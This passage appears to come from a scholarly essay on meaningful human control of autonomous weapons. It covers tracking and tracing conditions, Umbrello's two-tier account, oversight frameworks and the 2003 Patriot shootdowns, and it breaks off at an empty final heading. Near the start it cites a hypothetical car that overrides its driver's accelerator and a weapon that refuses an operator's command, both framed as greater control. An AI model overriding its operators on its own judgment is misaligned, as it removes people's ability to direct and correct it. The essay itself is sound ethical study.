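In their fictional example, John is driving home late and wants to pass an accident without stopping. His car overrides the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to help, because it puts the legal duty to rescue ahead of his plans. A weapon built on the same policy would refuse an operator's command to fire if it conflicted with the rules of engagement. More automation could therefore mean more human control, if the machine responds better to the reasons that matter.

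On this account, a system may be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or other people in the chain. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add companies, societies and states to the possible controllers. Tracing is narrower, since it requires at least one human being. A ministry's policy can shape what a weapon does, but the ministry still needs a person who understands the weapon and can answer for it.

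Distal reasons are hard to give to a machine. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that human subordinates absorb them through training, shared experience and conversation, while AI agents have no reliable equivalent. They propose that, before the agent acts, the person in charge should write down its rules, values and conditions for asking for help, then inspect its records afterwards and revise the rules. Their running example is an AI secretary that handles a researcher's correspondence. The method suits work in which early mistakes do little harm. With a weapon, much of the inspection and revision would have to happen in testing, because revising the rules after an attack would not help the people already harmed.

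### Which reasons, and whose?

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes two meanings of "track the reasons". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain together with the wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but not a normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. A drug addict has plenty of motivation but lacks the ability to respond to good reasons for stopping. He makes the same criticism of Umbrello (2020), who wrote that a system should vary with people's moral reasoning. Because people can reason badly, Veluwenkamp thinks it should vary with their normative reasons instead.

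If the planners of the Minab strike believed the building was military, the missiles responded perfectly to their motivating reasons. The missiles did not respond to the normative reason against the attack, which was that the building was a school.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They say that the weapon meets both conditions, since it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. On the normative reading, however, it would fail tracking. This has the awkward consequence that a weapon would not be under meaningful human control when a commander deliberately and successfully misused it.

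Veluwenkamp also raises a problem about assigning responsibility. Utilitarians and many others hold that moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If so, preventing civilian deaths is as much the designer's reason as the operator's, and we can't tell who is responsible from the fact that a weapon responds to that reason. One could reject agent-neutral reasons, or return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers a third option: tracking describes how a system should behave, and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

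That division would also solve the problem of the unlawful attack, because the commander would be responsible through tracing even if tracking failed. For designers, it shifts attention from whose wishes the weapon followed to what they understood about it. But tracing alone cannot settle whether designers are responsible for deaths in war. It requires someone who understands that others may *rightly* hold them responsible, and whether others may rightly hold designers responsible is the point in dispute.

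Another difficulty is that people disagree about what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they should be, and that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals. The scale from proximal to distal orders reasons but does not determine which should take priority, so another designer could reverse the policy in John's car and let him drive home.

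For weapons, the laws of war settle part of the disagreement but leave hard cases. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) describe a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters shot at American soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that might have contained civilians. The soldiers could destroy the building, go in at greater risk to themselves or withdraw. The legal principles gave them little guidance. An engineer who programs a weapon for such a situation has to decide how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians, or have someone else decide. In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, Scott Robbins also asks whether the subject, the person on whom a system acts, has the control they need. People under attack have very little.

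Despite this disagreement, the tracking condition is useful because it requires designers to state whose reasons they built the system to follow. Without that statement, a claim that a weapon "is under meaningful human control" is incomplete.

### One informed person, and the purpose of control

Tracing seems to require too few suitable people, since one is enough. A contractor could appoint a single engineer who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, while no one else understands it. The engineer might have no power to delay a sale or stop an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracing is only a necessary condition, and that they also want people throughout the chain to have the training and awareness their tasks require. That reply is fair, but it means that naming one informed person does not show a weapon is under control.

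In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) call for moral understanding from at least everyone whose decisions about design, deployment or use have moral implications. They also want records that connect those decisions to what the system does. They acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original condition.

The purpose of control also affects how many people need to understand a weapon and when they should intervene. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that humans can control AI-enabled weapons in various ways, and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. Davidovic has also argued that the purpose of control should determine its form. If the purpose is safety, people should intervene wherever doing so reduces errors, and nowhere else. If it is responsibility, policymakers have more freedom in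 where to place people, as long as those people know enough to answer for the result. If it is to respect the dignity of the people under attack, a human may have to make the final decision even when a machine would make fewer mistakes.

Tracking and tracing mainly serve safety and responsibility. A weapon could meet both conditions and still be unacceptable to someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies, an objection that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention at the start of their article.

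### From conditions to engineering

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, therefore derived four properties from the two conditions, using automated cars and hiring software as examples.

| Property | What it requires | How a car could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to work, and keep it within those limits | The designers specify roads and weather but ignore the values at stake |
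| Compatible representations | People and machine have matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities | The driver thinks the car is in charge, while the car treats the driver as in charge |
| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | The driver may take over at any time, but gets a warning only at the last second |
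| Links between human decisions and machine actions | People know their moral responsibility when they decide, and others can later find the decisions behind an outcome | After a crash, nobody can find out who chose the setting that caused it |

The stop button does not satisfy the third property because it gives authority without ensuring ability. The first property is harder to put into practice. Engineers can keep an aircraft inside a geographical boundary, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral boundaries will remain blurred, because people disagree about them and cannot reduce them to numbers.

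Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire at incoming missiles without human intervention, is a military example of the first property. According to van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, navies use its autonomous mode only in open waters against fast missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A system that never operates near a school does not need to recognise one, so restricting where a weapon is used can prevent mistakes that better sensors might not.

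Van Diggelen and colleagues want humans to make every moral decision, though a machine may carry out decisions that humans made earlier. They distinguish prior control, which humans exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it arises. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the situation than real-time control does. They usually favour making moral decisions as early as possible while allowing last-minute changes.

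Their "team design patterns" are reusable ways to divide the work. In one, a surveillance drone flies by itself until its supervisor notices civilians and takes over. In another, the supervisor sets a rule before take-off against flying low over civilians, and the drone follows it. The supervisor has less to do during the flight with the second pattern, but the drone must be able to recognise civilians.

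It is hard to tell when a machine merely carries out a human decision. A guided torpedo seems to do so. A naval mine that waits for the sound of a certain type of ship is a less clear case, and an unmanned vessel that attacks anything it classifies as a threat is less clear still. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave the boundary to expert judgement, so their rule gives the least guidance on the most disputed weapons.

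### Tests with soldiers and drivers

Van Diggelen and colleagues tested an early design with eight soldiers in virtual reality. The scenario put two teams, each with three soldiers and five unarmed robot dogs, in a town after an explosion in a block of flats. The soldiers thought control was important, but some did not want to have to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The first finding supports prior control, but the second suggests that people who give instructions in advance will still want to see what the robots do.

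More recent tests have focused on cars. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a driving simulator and based some of their questions on the four properties. Each person drove once manually and eight times with automated steering. In half the automated drives, the person and the car steered together through forces on the wheel. In the other half, the car gave up control when the person turned the wheel firmly enough. Every automated drive included a silent failure that would have made the car hit a motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened.

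Drivers felt that the car understood them less when they had to steer harder against it. They also reported less control when its intentions differed from theirs or it resisted their steering, and more control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted. This supports the idea that designers can measure part of tracking. However, the participants were young people from one university community. The researchers had also warned them that the automation might cause collisions, so they were probably much more alert than a driver who has used a reliable system for months. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

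An earlier study, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used interviews with people who drove Teslas with the "Full Self-Driving" software. Drivers tended to feel safer and trust the car more when it tracked their reasons, but there were notable exceptions, so feeling safe is an unreliable sign of control.

Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, brings together the simulator and interview research. Suryana also built a software layer that works alongside a car's existing controls and evaluates the car's possible paths according to the reasons of the people involved. Suryana concludes that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. To find out whether a weapon meets the tracing condition, an investigator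 would have to establish what its designers and commanders understood, from their records and their own accounts.

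## The two-tier account applied to a drone that kills civilians

Ekelhof located human control in the planning that precedes an attack, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven located it in the way people build and understand a system. Neither is enough alone, because a careful plan achieves little if the weapon does not keep to it, and a weapon that responds well to human reasons still needs people to supply them. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, joined the two approaches, arguing that an autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control only if both tiers are in place and connected. He expanded the argument later that year in a doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), and then in a book for a wider audience, *Designed for Death*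 (2022).

### What each tier supplies

Umbrello starts from systems theory, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone. He treats a weapon, its software, its makers and the staff who plan its missions as parts of one system, in which a change to one part can alter what the others do. Systems engineering, which developed in the defence sector, applies the same idea to building things. Engineers find out early what the client needs and consider the product's whole lifecycle.

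Engineers need planners to supply norms, objectives and limits, because an engineer cannot decide alone which targets a drone may attack or how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Planners are also among the people whose reasons the weapon must track, so engineers need to know who they are and what they intend. Planners, in turn, need to know what the weapon can do. Without the design tier, Umbrello writes, the armed forces have "an opaque and nebulous lethal tool". Nobody can sensibly decide whether to use a drone against a particular target, a choice soldiers call "weaponeering", without understanding how the drone behaves.

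A failure in either tier can undo good work in the other. The missiles that hit the school at Minab flew to the coordinates planners had given them, so missiles that followed instructions more reliably would not have helped. A well-checked plan also fails if the drone strays outside its assigned area.

### Why "full" autonomy might not matter

Umbrello's boldest conclusion from this is that a weapon at Sharkey's level 5, which selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement, need not be a problem. One of his arguments is that "full" autonomy is a misleading name. He cites a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, which says that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Both act within a plan that other people have made. In a strike like the one Ekelhof describes, the pilot contributes so little that replacing the pilot with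 a machine seems harmless to Umbrello.

The comparison with soldiers is weaker than it seems, because a weapon cannot be held personally responsible the way a soldier can for shooting prisoners while carrying out a lawful plan. Planning limits where and when a weapon may kill, but someone must still be responsible for what it does within those limits. The surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example could easily have been inside an approved area.

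Umbrello also argues, following Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, that more automation can bring more control if the weapon responds to general reasons as well, such as avoiding casualties on its own side. He adds that a commander who cannot tell why the weapon is doing what it does lacks meaningful control, even with a kill switch.

Umbrello is right about the switch, but his argument depends on a machine that can recognise general reasons reliably. In his dissertation he grants that engineers find it much harder to design for general reasons than for specific commands. As evidence that it is possible, he points out that drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper already take off, navigate and land without an operator's control, but none of those tasks requires a judgement about civilians.

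Umbrello also loosens the tracing condition by allowing the controller to be either an individual or a group, such as the armed forces together with the firms that supply them. This makes the condition easier to meet, but it would take a separate argument to show that such a group can be responsible for anything.

### Three versions of the same strike

Umbrello tests his account on a case that critics of autonomous weapons often raise, in which the weapon kills civilians. He gives few details, so suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy an ammunition depot. The planners estimate that the strike will kill at most three civilians, and the commander accepts this as proportionate.

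The drone destroys the depot and kills two civilians nearby, which is within the estimate made before launch. For Umbrello, the weapon has not malfunctioned, because people assessed and accepted this risk beforehand. The deaths result from decisions made at the briefing, so the planners and the commander are responsible for them, just as they would be if a pilot had dropped the bomb.

Suppose the drone kills twelve civilians, more than the planners estimated. Umbrello treats this as a sign of "technical recalcitrance", his term for a system that departs from what people intended. Investigators must then examine the histories of the drone's design and use to establish whether its makers built it to respond as fully as possible to the intentions of the people concerned. In a later chapter of the dissertation, Umbrello is more careful and says that a disproportionate strike need not be the system's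 fault. The intelligence may have been wrong, the planners may have misjudged the harm or chosen too large a munition, or people may have arrived after launch. Responsibility therefore depends on what the investigators find. If the estimate was careless, the planners are responsible. If the drone hit a market because its engineers skipped a test, the engineers and their firm share responsibility with any commander who knew about the missing test.

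If the investigators find that the drone was never built to take the planners' limit into account, perhaps because it could recognise military lorries but could not detect people at all, then according to the dissertation it "cannot be said to be under" meaningful human control. Commanders are not permitted to choose such a weapon, and using it is unlawful. The published article omits the "not", which reverses the verdict, but its next sentence calls the deployment unlawful, which makes sense only with the dissertation's wording. Umbrello suggests that this kind of failure could serve as a criterion for banning weapons.

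He does not say who answers for the deaths in this last version. The obvious candidates are the officials who approved the drone without finding out what it could do, and the makers if they sold it for a task they knew it could not perform. Launching a weapon that nobody understands is usually negligent, so someone will often be to blame. But if everyone took reasonable care and was still mistaken, nobody meets the tracing condition and there is again a responsibility gap. Concluding that nobody should have used the drone is useful for the next mission, but it doesn't establish who must answer to the relatives of the dead.

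Investigators also have to compare the whole attack with the plan, because the death toll alone is a poor way to tell the versions apart. If the drone mistakes a neighbouring house for the depot and kills two people, the total is within the estimate, but nobody approved an attack on the house. The commander accepted two or three deaths as a side effect of destroying the depot.

### Does approval make the killing permissible?

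Umbrello says that a killing within the agreed estimate is not wrong in itself, to the extent that the assessment followed existing norms on proportionality. That qualification matters because a commander can approve a careless estimate, or accept three deaths to destroy an empty depot. Approval in advance helps to establish who made the decision, but it does not justify a bad one.

The legal duty also continues after approval. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a school bus stops beside the depot after launch, a pilot who can see it must break off the attack. Ekelhof's pilot could not have seen the bus through the cloud, so human pilots can face this problem too. An autonomous drone could abort only if it or a supervisor recognised the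 bus.

### Value sensitive design

To explain how engineers could build a weapon that keeps to the plan, Umbrello turns to value sensitive design. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed this method for taking ethical values into account while a technology is still taking shape. It combines three kinds of work:

- Conceptual investigations ask which values are at stake, what they mean and how to trade them off.
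- Empirical investigations ask whom the technology affects and what those people care about.
- Technical investigations ask how existing technology supports or obstructs the values, and how a new design could do better.

Designers can do the conceptual, empirical and technical work in any order and repeat it. For the drone, they might define what counts as a military target in the conceptual work, study how planners use damage estimates in the empirical work, and measure what the drone's camera can distinguish at night in the technical work.

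Umbrello and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel adapted the method to artificial intelligence. Designers analyse the context, identify values, turn the values into design requirements, and build and test prototypes. For weapons, Umbrello takes the values to promote from the laws of war. They include distinction (the duty to tell civilians from military targets), proportionality, military necessity and limits on the means of warfare. The values to respect are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which come from a European Union expert group on AI. Designers should promote the laws of war as far as possible, and treat the AI values as constraints that any acceptable design must meet.

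That ranking seems backwards for a weapon. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians is binding law, and an engineer should not treat it as a goal to work towards while meeting other requirements strictly.

In his worked example, Umbrello starts from distinction and connects it to the prevention of harm. He then derives a norm that designers should state requirements they can test and introduce the system in small steps. From this norm he derives the tasks of checking the model's accuracy, testing it with inputs meant to fool it, and monitoring it in real time. He also connects distinction to human autonomy, which leads him to a manual override or kill switch.

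These requirements are sensible, but an engineer would need much more detail. "Adversarial testing" does not specify how often a drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, and it could also apply to a program that screens job applicants. Umbrello presents the requirements as illustrations and expects better techniques to replace them. The kill switch is harder to reconcile with his theory, because it reintroduces a supervisor he considers unnecessary.

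A more serious problem in Umbrello's analysis of the context is his suggestion that designers of aerial weapons might set aside discrimination between targets as a technical requirement, because planners deal with it in the briefing. His own example later makes distinction the main value to promote. Minab shows that if engineers leave discrimination to the planners and the planners' file is out of date, the weapon cannot catch the error, and the two tiers are connected only by each side's assumption that the other has checked.

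### Who is a stakeholder?

In value sensitive design, a stakeholder is someone whose interests the designers should consider. Direct stakeholders use the technology, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Umbrello uses the word in this way when he describes military planners as people for whom industry can design weapons. But in the dissertation he also uses it for those who are responsible for a weapon. He calls the firms direct stakeholders, partly because a weapon's design history traces back to them, and says they should not be allowed to "abdicate their moral responsibility" to commanders.

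Being responsible for a weapon does not entitle anyone to have it serve their interests. A commander's need to understand the drone is a good reason to change its design, but a programmer's responsibility for its errors creates duties without giving the programmer a similar claim on the design. Umbrello conflates responsibility with such a claim when he writes that weapons should respond to the "fundamentally economic values" of industry as well as to military aims and the law. He believes engineering and regulation can reconcile these values. Sometimes they can, but six more months of testing might save civilians and lose the firm a contract. Since the tracking condition concerns moral reasons, the firm's profit should not affect how the weapon behaves.

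Civilians under attack have the most at stake and no responsibility for the weapon. Umbrello's process includes them mainly through the laws of war, which designers consult as a list of values. The needs he proposes to investigate are those of people within the military-industrial complex. Designers cannot interview the civilians whom a future war will reach, but they could consult survivors of earlier strikes and organisations that document civilian harm. Otherwise, the empirical investigation will cover only the needs of people who make and use weapons.

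This affects Umbrello's main practical proposal, a closer partnership between the military and industry. He wants the experts who plan operations to join the design team, rather than have firms build a weapon in isolation and then market it. In his dissertation, he also wants monitoring and redesign to continue after delivery, and he writes that the much-criticised alliance of military and industry becomes useful if people design its institutions to support the laws of war.

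The best reason for the proposal is that it would spread knowledge. Joint design work might have revealed, before Minab, that some Central Command staff and Maven's contractor had different ideas about who would catch outdated records. But a firm that profits from selling autonomy would gain more influence over what the armed forces think they need, and close colleagues may be slow to report each other's mistakes. Umbrello calls the division between military and industry merely "performative". If that were true, it would be harder to say whether the military or the contractor should answer for the twelve deaths.

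### Targets that nobody has seen in advance

Umbrello concedes that his account works less well for ground weapons. Situations often change even within their assigned area, and because these weapons are close to their targets, more depends on what they detect at the time. He accepts that planning may then provide too little control and hopes design can make up for it. For example, the weapon could respond to a commander beside it or to one who supervises from a distance.

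But he has argued that both tiers are necessary. If planning is insufficient on the ground, he cannot claim that better design restores control without giving up that argument. He could reply that planning is only weaker in these cases and still sets limits. Even so, his remedy relies on a commander who follows the fight as it happens, which is the kind of supervision that full autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary.

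The distinction should also rest on how much planners know about the target and its surroundings, rather than on whether the weapon operates in the air or on the ground. Loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, are aerial weapons that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. The Harpy can hunt radars for up to nine hours. For the ammunition depot, planners need one estimate for one place. For a radar that can move, they would need an estimate for every place it might be during those nine hours, and would have to accept the worst of them. That may be possible over an empty desert. Near a town, the worst case might be a radar parked beside a full school, and no reasonable commander could approve that strike in advance. By contrast, a gun on the ground that fires only at incoming shells is fairly predictable.

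Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that operational constraints and targeting parameters set in advance can preserve clear lines of responsibility and control, even when a weapon attacks without human input at the time. His argument is most convincing when the limits are tight. Amoroso and Tamburrini want to separate meaningful control from perfunctory control, and a loitering munition does poorly on their three functions. A court might hold a commander accountable, but nobody may be able to stop a malfunctioning munition in time, and approving a search area is hardly a decision about the person who turns out to be in it.

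Umbrello's policy conclusions rest on the same doubtful line. He opposes a ban on autonomy as such and would regulate ground, aerial and naval systems separately. He admits that governments could design weapons to fall outside very specific categories. In his foreword to *Designed for Death*, the military ethicist Jai Galliott praises this "middle path". Galliott expects that only states with no plans to build autonomous weapons would sign a total ban, which would leave the others without rules. This forecast about governments gives no reason to think that a drone over a town is under control. Rules on the size of the search area, the length of the search and the kind of target would fit the two-tier account better than a division by air, land and sea.

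Umbrello is less permissive than this may suggest. He says in the article that he does not advocate developing fully autonomous weapons, and he expresses sympathy for the objection from human dignity at the end of the dissertation. He also says that such weapons should remain prohibited until they can judge situations well enough to respect the laws protecting people out of the fight, such as the wounded or those who surrender. If states applied that condition strictly, it would exclude many of the weapons his main argument seems to allow.

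### Weapons that learn

Sparrow excused programmers mainly because a learning machine may do things they neither encouraged nor foresaw. Umbrello takes this difficulty seriously, and he and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a program to select returns for closer inspection. The designers remove ethnicity from the data to prevent bias, and then remove postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The program may still learn a biased rule from past decisions or from some combination of the remaining data, and the designers may be unable to find the rule by examining the network. Umbrello says learning can "disembody" a value that the designers had built in.

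Umbrello would extend design over the weapon's whole lifecycle. Makers should start with small trials, expand them gradually as medical researchers do with new drugs, keep monitoring the system in service, and recall it for redesign if its behaviour drifts. He criticises William Roper, a former head of acquisition for the US Air Force, who said that it was "better to let the AI start doing and learning" than to study it first. Umbrello would prohibit any weapon that its makers cannot monitor and test in this way.

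This gives designers a clear forward-looking responsibility, and a firm that stopped monitoring would be negligent. Freezing the software after testing would prevent further changes in the field, but not mistakes it had already learned. Neither monitoring nor freezing helps the people the weapon kills the first time it behaves unexpectedly. Himmelreich's argument about commanders may apply here too. A firm that releases a learning weapon controls whether anyone is exposed to the risk, even though it can't control which mistake the weapon will make.

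*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) similarly argues that self-learning weapons can be acceptable under some restricted conditions despite their unpredictability, and proposes collective responsibility as a way to close the gap. It still concludes that states should prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop. One can therefore accept some unpredictability without accepting Umbrello's view of full autonomy.

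### Could have control, or does?

Umbrello's central claim is that a fully autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control if planners and designers meet strict conditions in both tiers. This is a good reply to the view that autonomy rules out control by definition, but it does not show that any existing weapon meets the conditions. A ministry could draw a diagram linking planners to engineers even if nobody understood the drone.

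*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ways this can happen. The person in control may be poorly trained, may not fully understand the system or know how it makes decisions, or may misjudge what it can do. These are facts about particular people, so an inspector would have to question the commander and the engineers and check test results and training records before concluding that they have control.

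### Verdiesen's framework of oversight

Someone also has to do the inspecting, and *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) presents a framework for this. Verdiesen developed it while working for the Dutch army and published an earlier version with Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. The framework has three layers: the weapon itself (technical), the people who work with it (socio-technical) and the institutions that supervise them (governance). It covers each layer before, during and after a weapon's use, and Verdiesen lists the instruments available in the Netherlands for each of the nine combinations.

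| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The UN or NATO issues a mandate for the mission | The military runs its own targeting process, with no independent monitor | The government reports to parliament and sometimes orders a further review five years later |
| Socio-technical | Commanders set the rules of engagement and the area of responsibility | A forward air controller can control the release of ordinary weapons, but nobody controls the specific actions of a fully autonomous one | The unit files a report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
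| Technical | Staff set the weapon's permitted level of control | Some missiles accept corrections, while an autonomous weapon corrects itself | The military assesses the damage |

The middle column contains two gaps. No independent institution oversees weapons while they are in use, and people lose control over how an autonomous weapon pursues its goal once it is in flight. Accountability, as Verdiesen uses the term, requires a person to explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Accountability can fail because nobody can retrieve the data from the machine, because operators lack the skill or motivation to interpret its behaviour, or because no institution requires anyone to explain their conduct.

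Verdiesen places Umbrello's account in the socio-technical layer and says that it disregards governance. Umbrello had anticipated this criticism in his dissertation, where he discusses an earlier version of the framework and argues that the operational tier already serves as the higher level of governance. Verdiesen's position is more convincing because, although military planning can restrain a weapon, the planners belong to the organisation whose conduct is in question. If the drone kills twelve people because of a careless estimate, the staff who produced the estimate should not judge it.

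Verdiesen's own proposal requires less technical knowledge from investigators. She simulated the planning and evaluation of flights by autonomous surveillance drones. Users set observable criteria before take-off and, after landing, checked the drone's behaviour during the flight against them, treating the drone as a black box. For the depot strike, such a check might show that the drone had left its permitted area, but not why. To divide responsibility between the engineers and the planners, investigators would still need the design history that Umbrello wants them to trace. Verdiesen calls the simulation a toy example, and it could not detect or stop a violation during the flight.

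The framework also shows that the two groups whom Umbrello wants to share responsibility differ in whom they answer to. Soldiers who break military law may have to explain themselves to a military court. Verdiesen and her colleagues point out that engineers work between the market, the state and science, and have no clearly defined forum of their own. Engineers' professional codes are often too weak to serve as regulation, so methods such as value sensitive design have become a substitute. A design team can use these methods to examine its own choices, but they cannot compel a firm to hand over its test records after a strike.

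## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: causes in design, blame on the crew

Umbrello wants investigators to trace a wrongful killing back through the histories of the weapon's use and design. British and American investigators did something close to this after US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The American firm Raytheon makes the Patriot, a ground-based system of radars, computers and launchers that destroys missiles and aircraft in flight. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects, and the crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen.

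### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

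On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also took the aircraft for a missile and concluded that it was under attack. US Central Command's investigators found that the reports reinforced one another, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The second battery launched two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. White's father said that his son had less than ten seconds after seeing the launches, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten version of an NBC report.

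It is less clear what the humans decided in this second case. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch. Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, describes a more automatic sequence in *Blue On Blue*, based partly on unnamed Army sources. Riggs was told that an officer ordered the launchers into operating status, which led to an automated launch. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying as fast as a missile, but the Patriots were launched before anyone checked.

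The Tornado's crew were killed after a human approved the computer's classification, which is level 3 on Sharkey's scale. If Riggs is right, the shootdown that killed White was closer to level 4, because the system carried on by itself once an officer had made it ready.

### Sorting the causes

The RAF's Board of Inquiry found eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, five of them on the Patriot side. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot's performance throughout the war. Neither used Umbrello's terms, but most of their findings fit his design tier, his operational tier or the connection between the two.

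| Cause | What went wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado matched it | The join |
| Automatic operation | The software, displays and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which this war did not bring | The join |
| Training and doctrine | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms | Operational |
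| Rules of engagement | The rules for self-defence did not stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | Operational |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit might give no warning of one | Design, but of the aircraft |
| The battery's IFF | Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | Operational |
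| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery | Operational |
| Air routes | Planners set the route home without allowing for the Patriots' positions | Operational |
| Shared air picture | Patriots, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably combine what they detected | Design |
| Known IFF weakness | The encrypted mode had performed badly in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it | The join |

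Engineers who do not know where an army will fight next have good reason to define a threat broadly, since missing a real missile could kill the whole crew. By March 2003, planners knew where the army would fight, and the Board of Inquiry thought the Patriot's classification criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrowing them required combining the planners' knowledge of Iraq with the engineers' knowledge of the software.

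The automatic procedures had a similar problem. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war's thirty days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would report 41 false missiles along with the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every report would be wrong about four times in five. In a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same software's reports would be very trustworthy. Their reliability therefore depended on the ratio of missiles to friendly flights, which no laboratory test of the software could reveal.

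Several of these causes were also necessary for the result. The Board of Inquiry concluded that a working transponder on the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The question of whose failure made the difference therefore has too many answers, including engineers who worked on the Tornado and may have had nothing to do with the Patriot.

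### What people knew beforehand

Sparrow's excuse for programmers, that they could not foresee what a learning machine would do, does not fit the Patriot, because its faults were already known. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of encrypted IFF was "not exactly a surprise", and said it was puzzled why the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Here the design tier includes both the contractor and the officials who decide which repairs to fund.

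Riggs reported other warnings. According to an internal Army report, a Patriot battery in Jordan had picked up false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs's team was with soldiers in Kuwait as they prepared to respond to an apparent missile, when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander later demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, and the company's trainer said he could not reproduce the false tracks for training.

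Ted Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of the Patriot, told Riggs that this prior knowledge raised questions of negligence. It does. But judging by Riggs's account, although the soldiers and the contractor's staff knew that the system was unreliable and showed false tracks, nobody on the spot understood why well enough to predict when it would fail, so it is doubtful that anyone there met the tracing condition. They still knew enough to have a forward-looking duty to warn the pilots. White's father said that his son's only warning was the news of the Tornado.

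A human crew could act as the fail-safe that Amoroso and Tamburrini require, given enough time or a recent reason for suspicion. About 100 miles south of the battery that killed White, another Patriot crew had orders to fire at the second F/A-18, according to Riggs's sources. Its officers, who were further from the front and had more time, waited, looked at the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White detected fifteen apparent missiles at once. It had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

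### Who answered for the deaths

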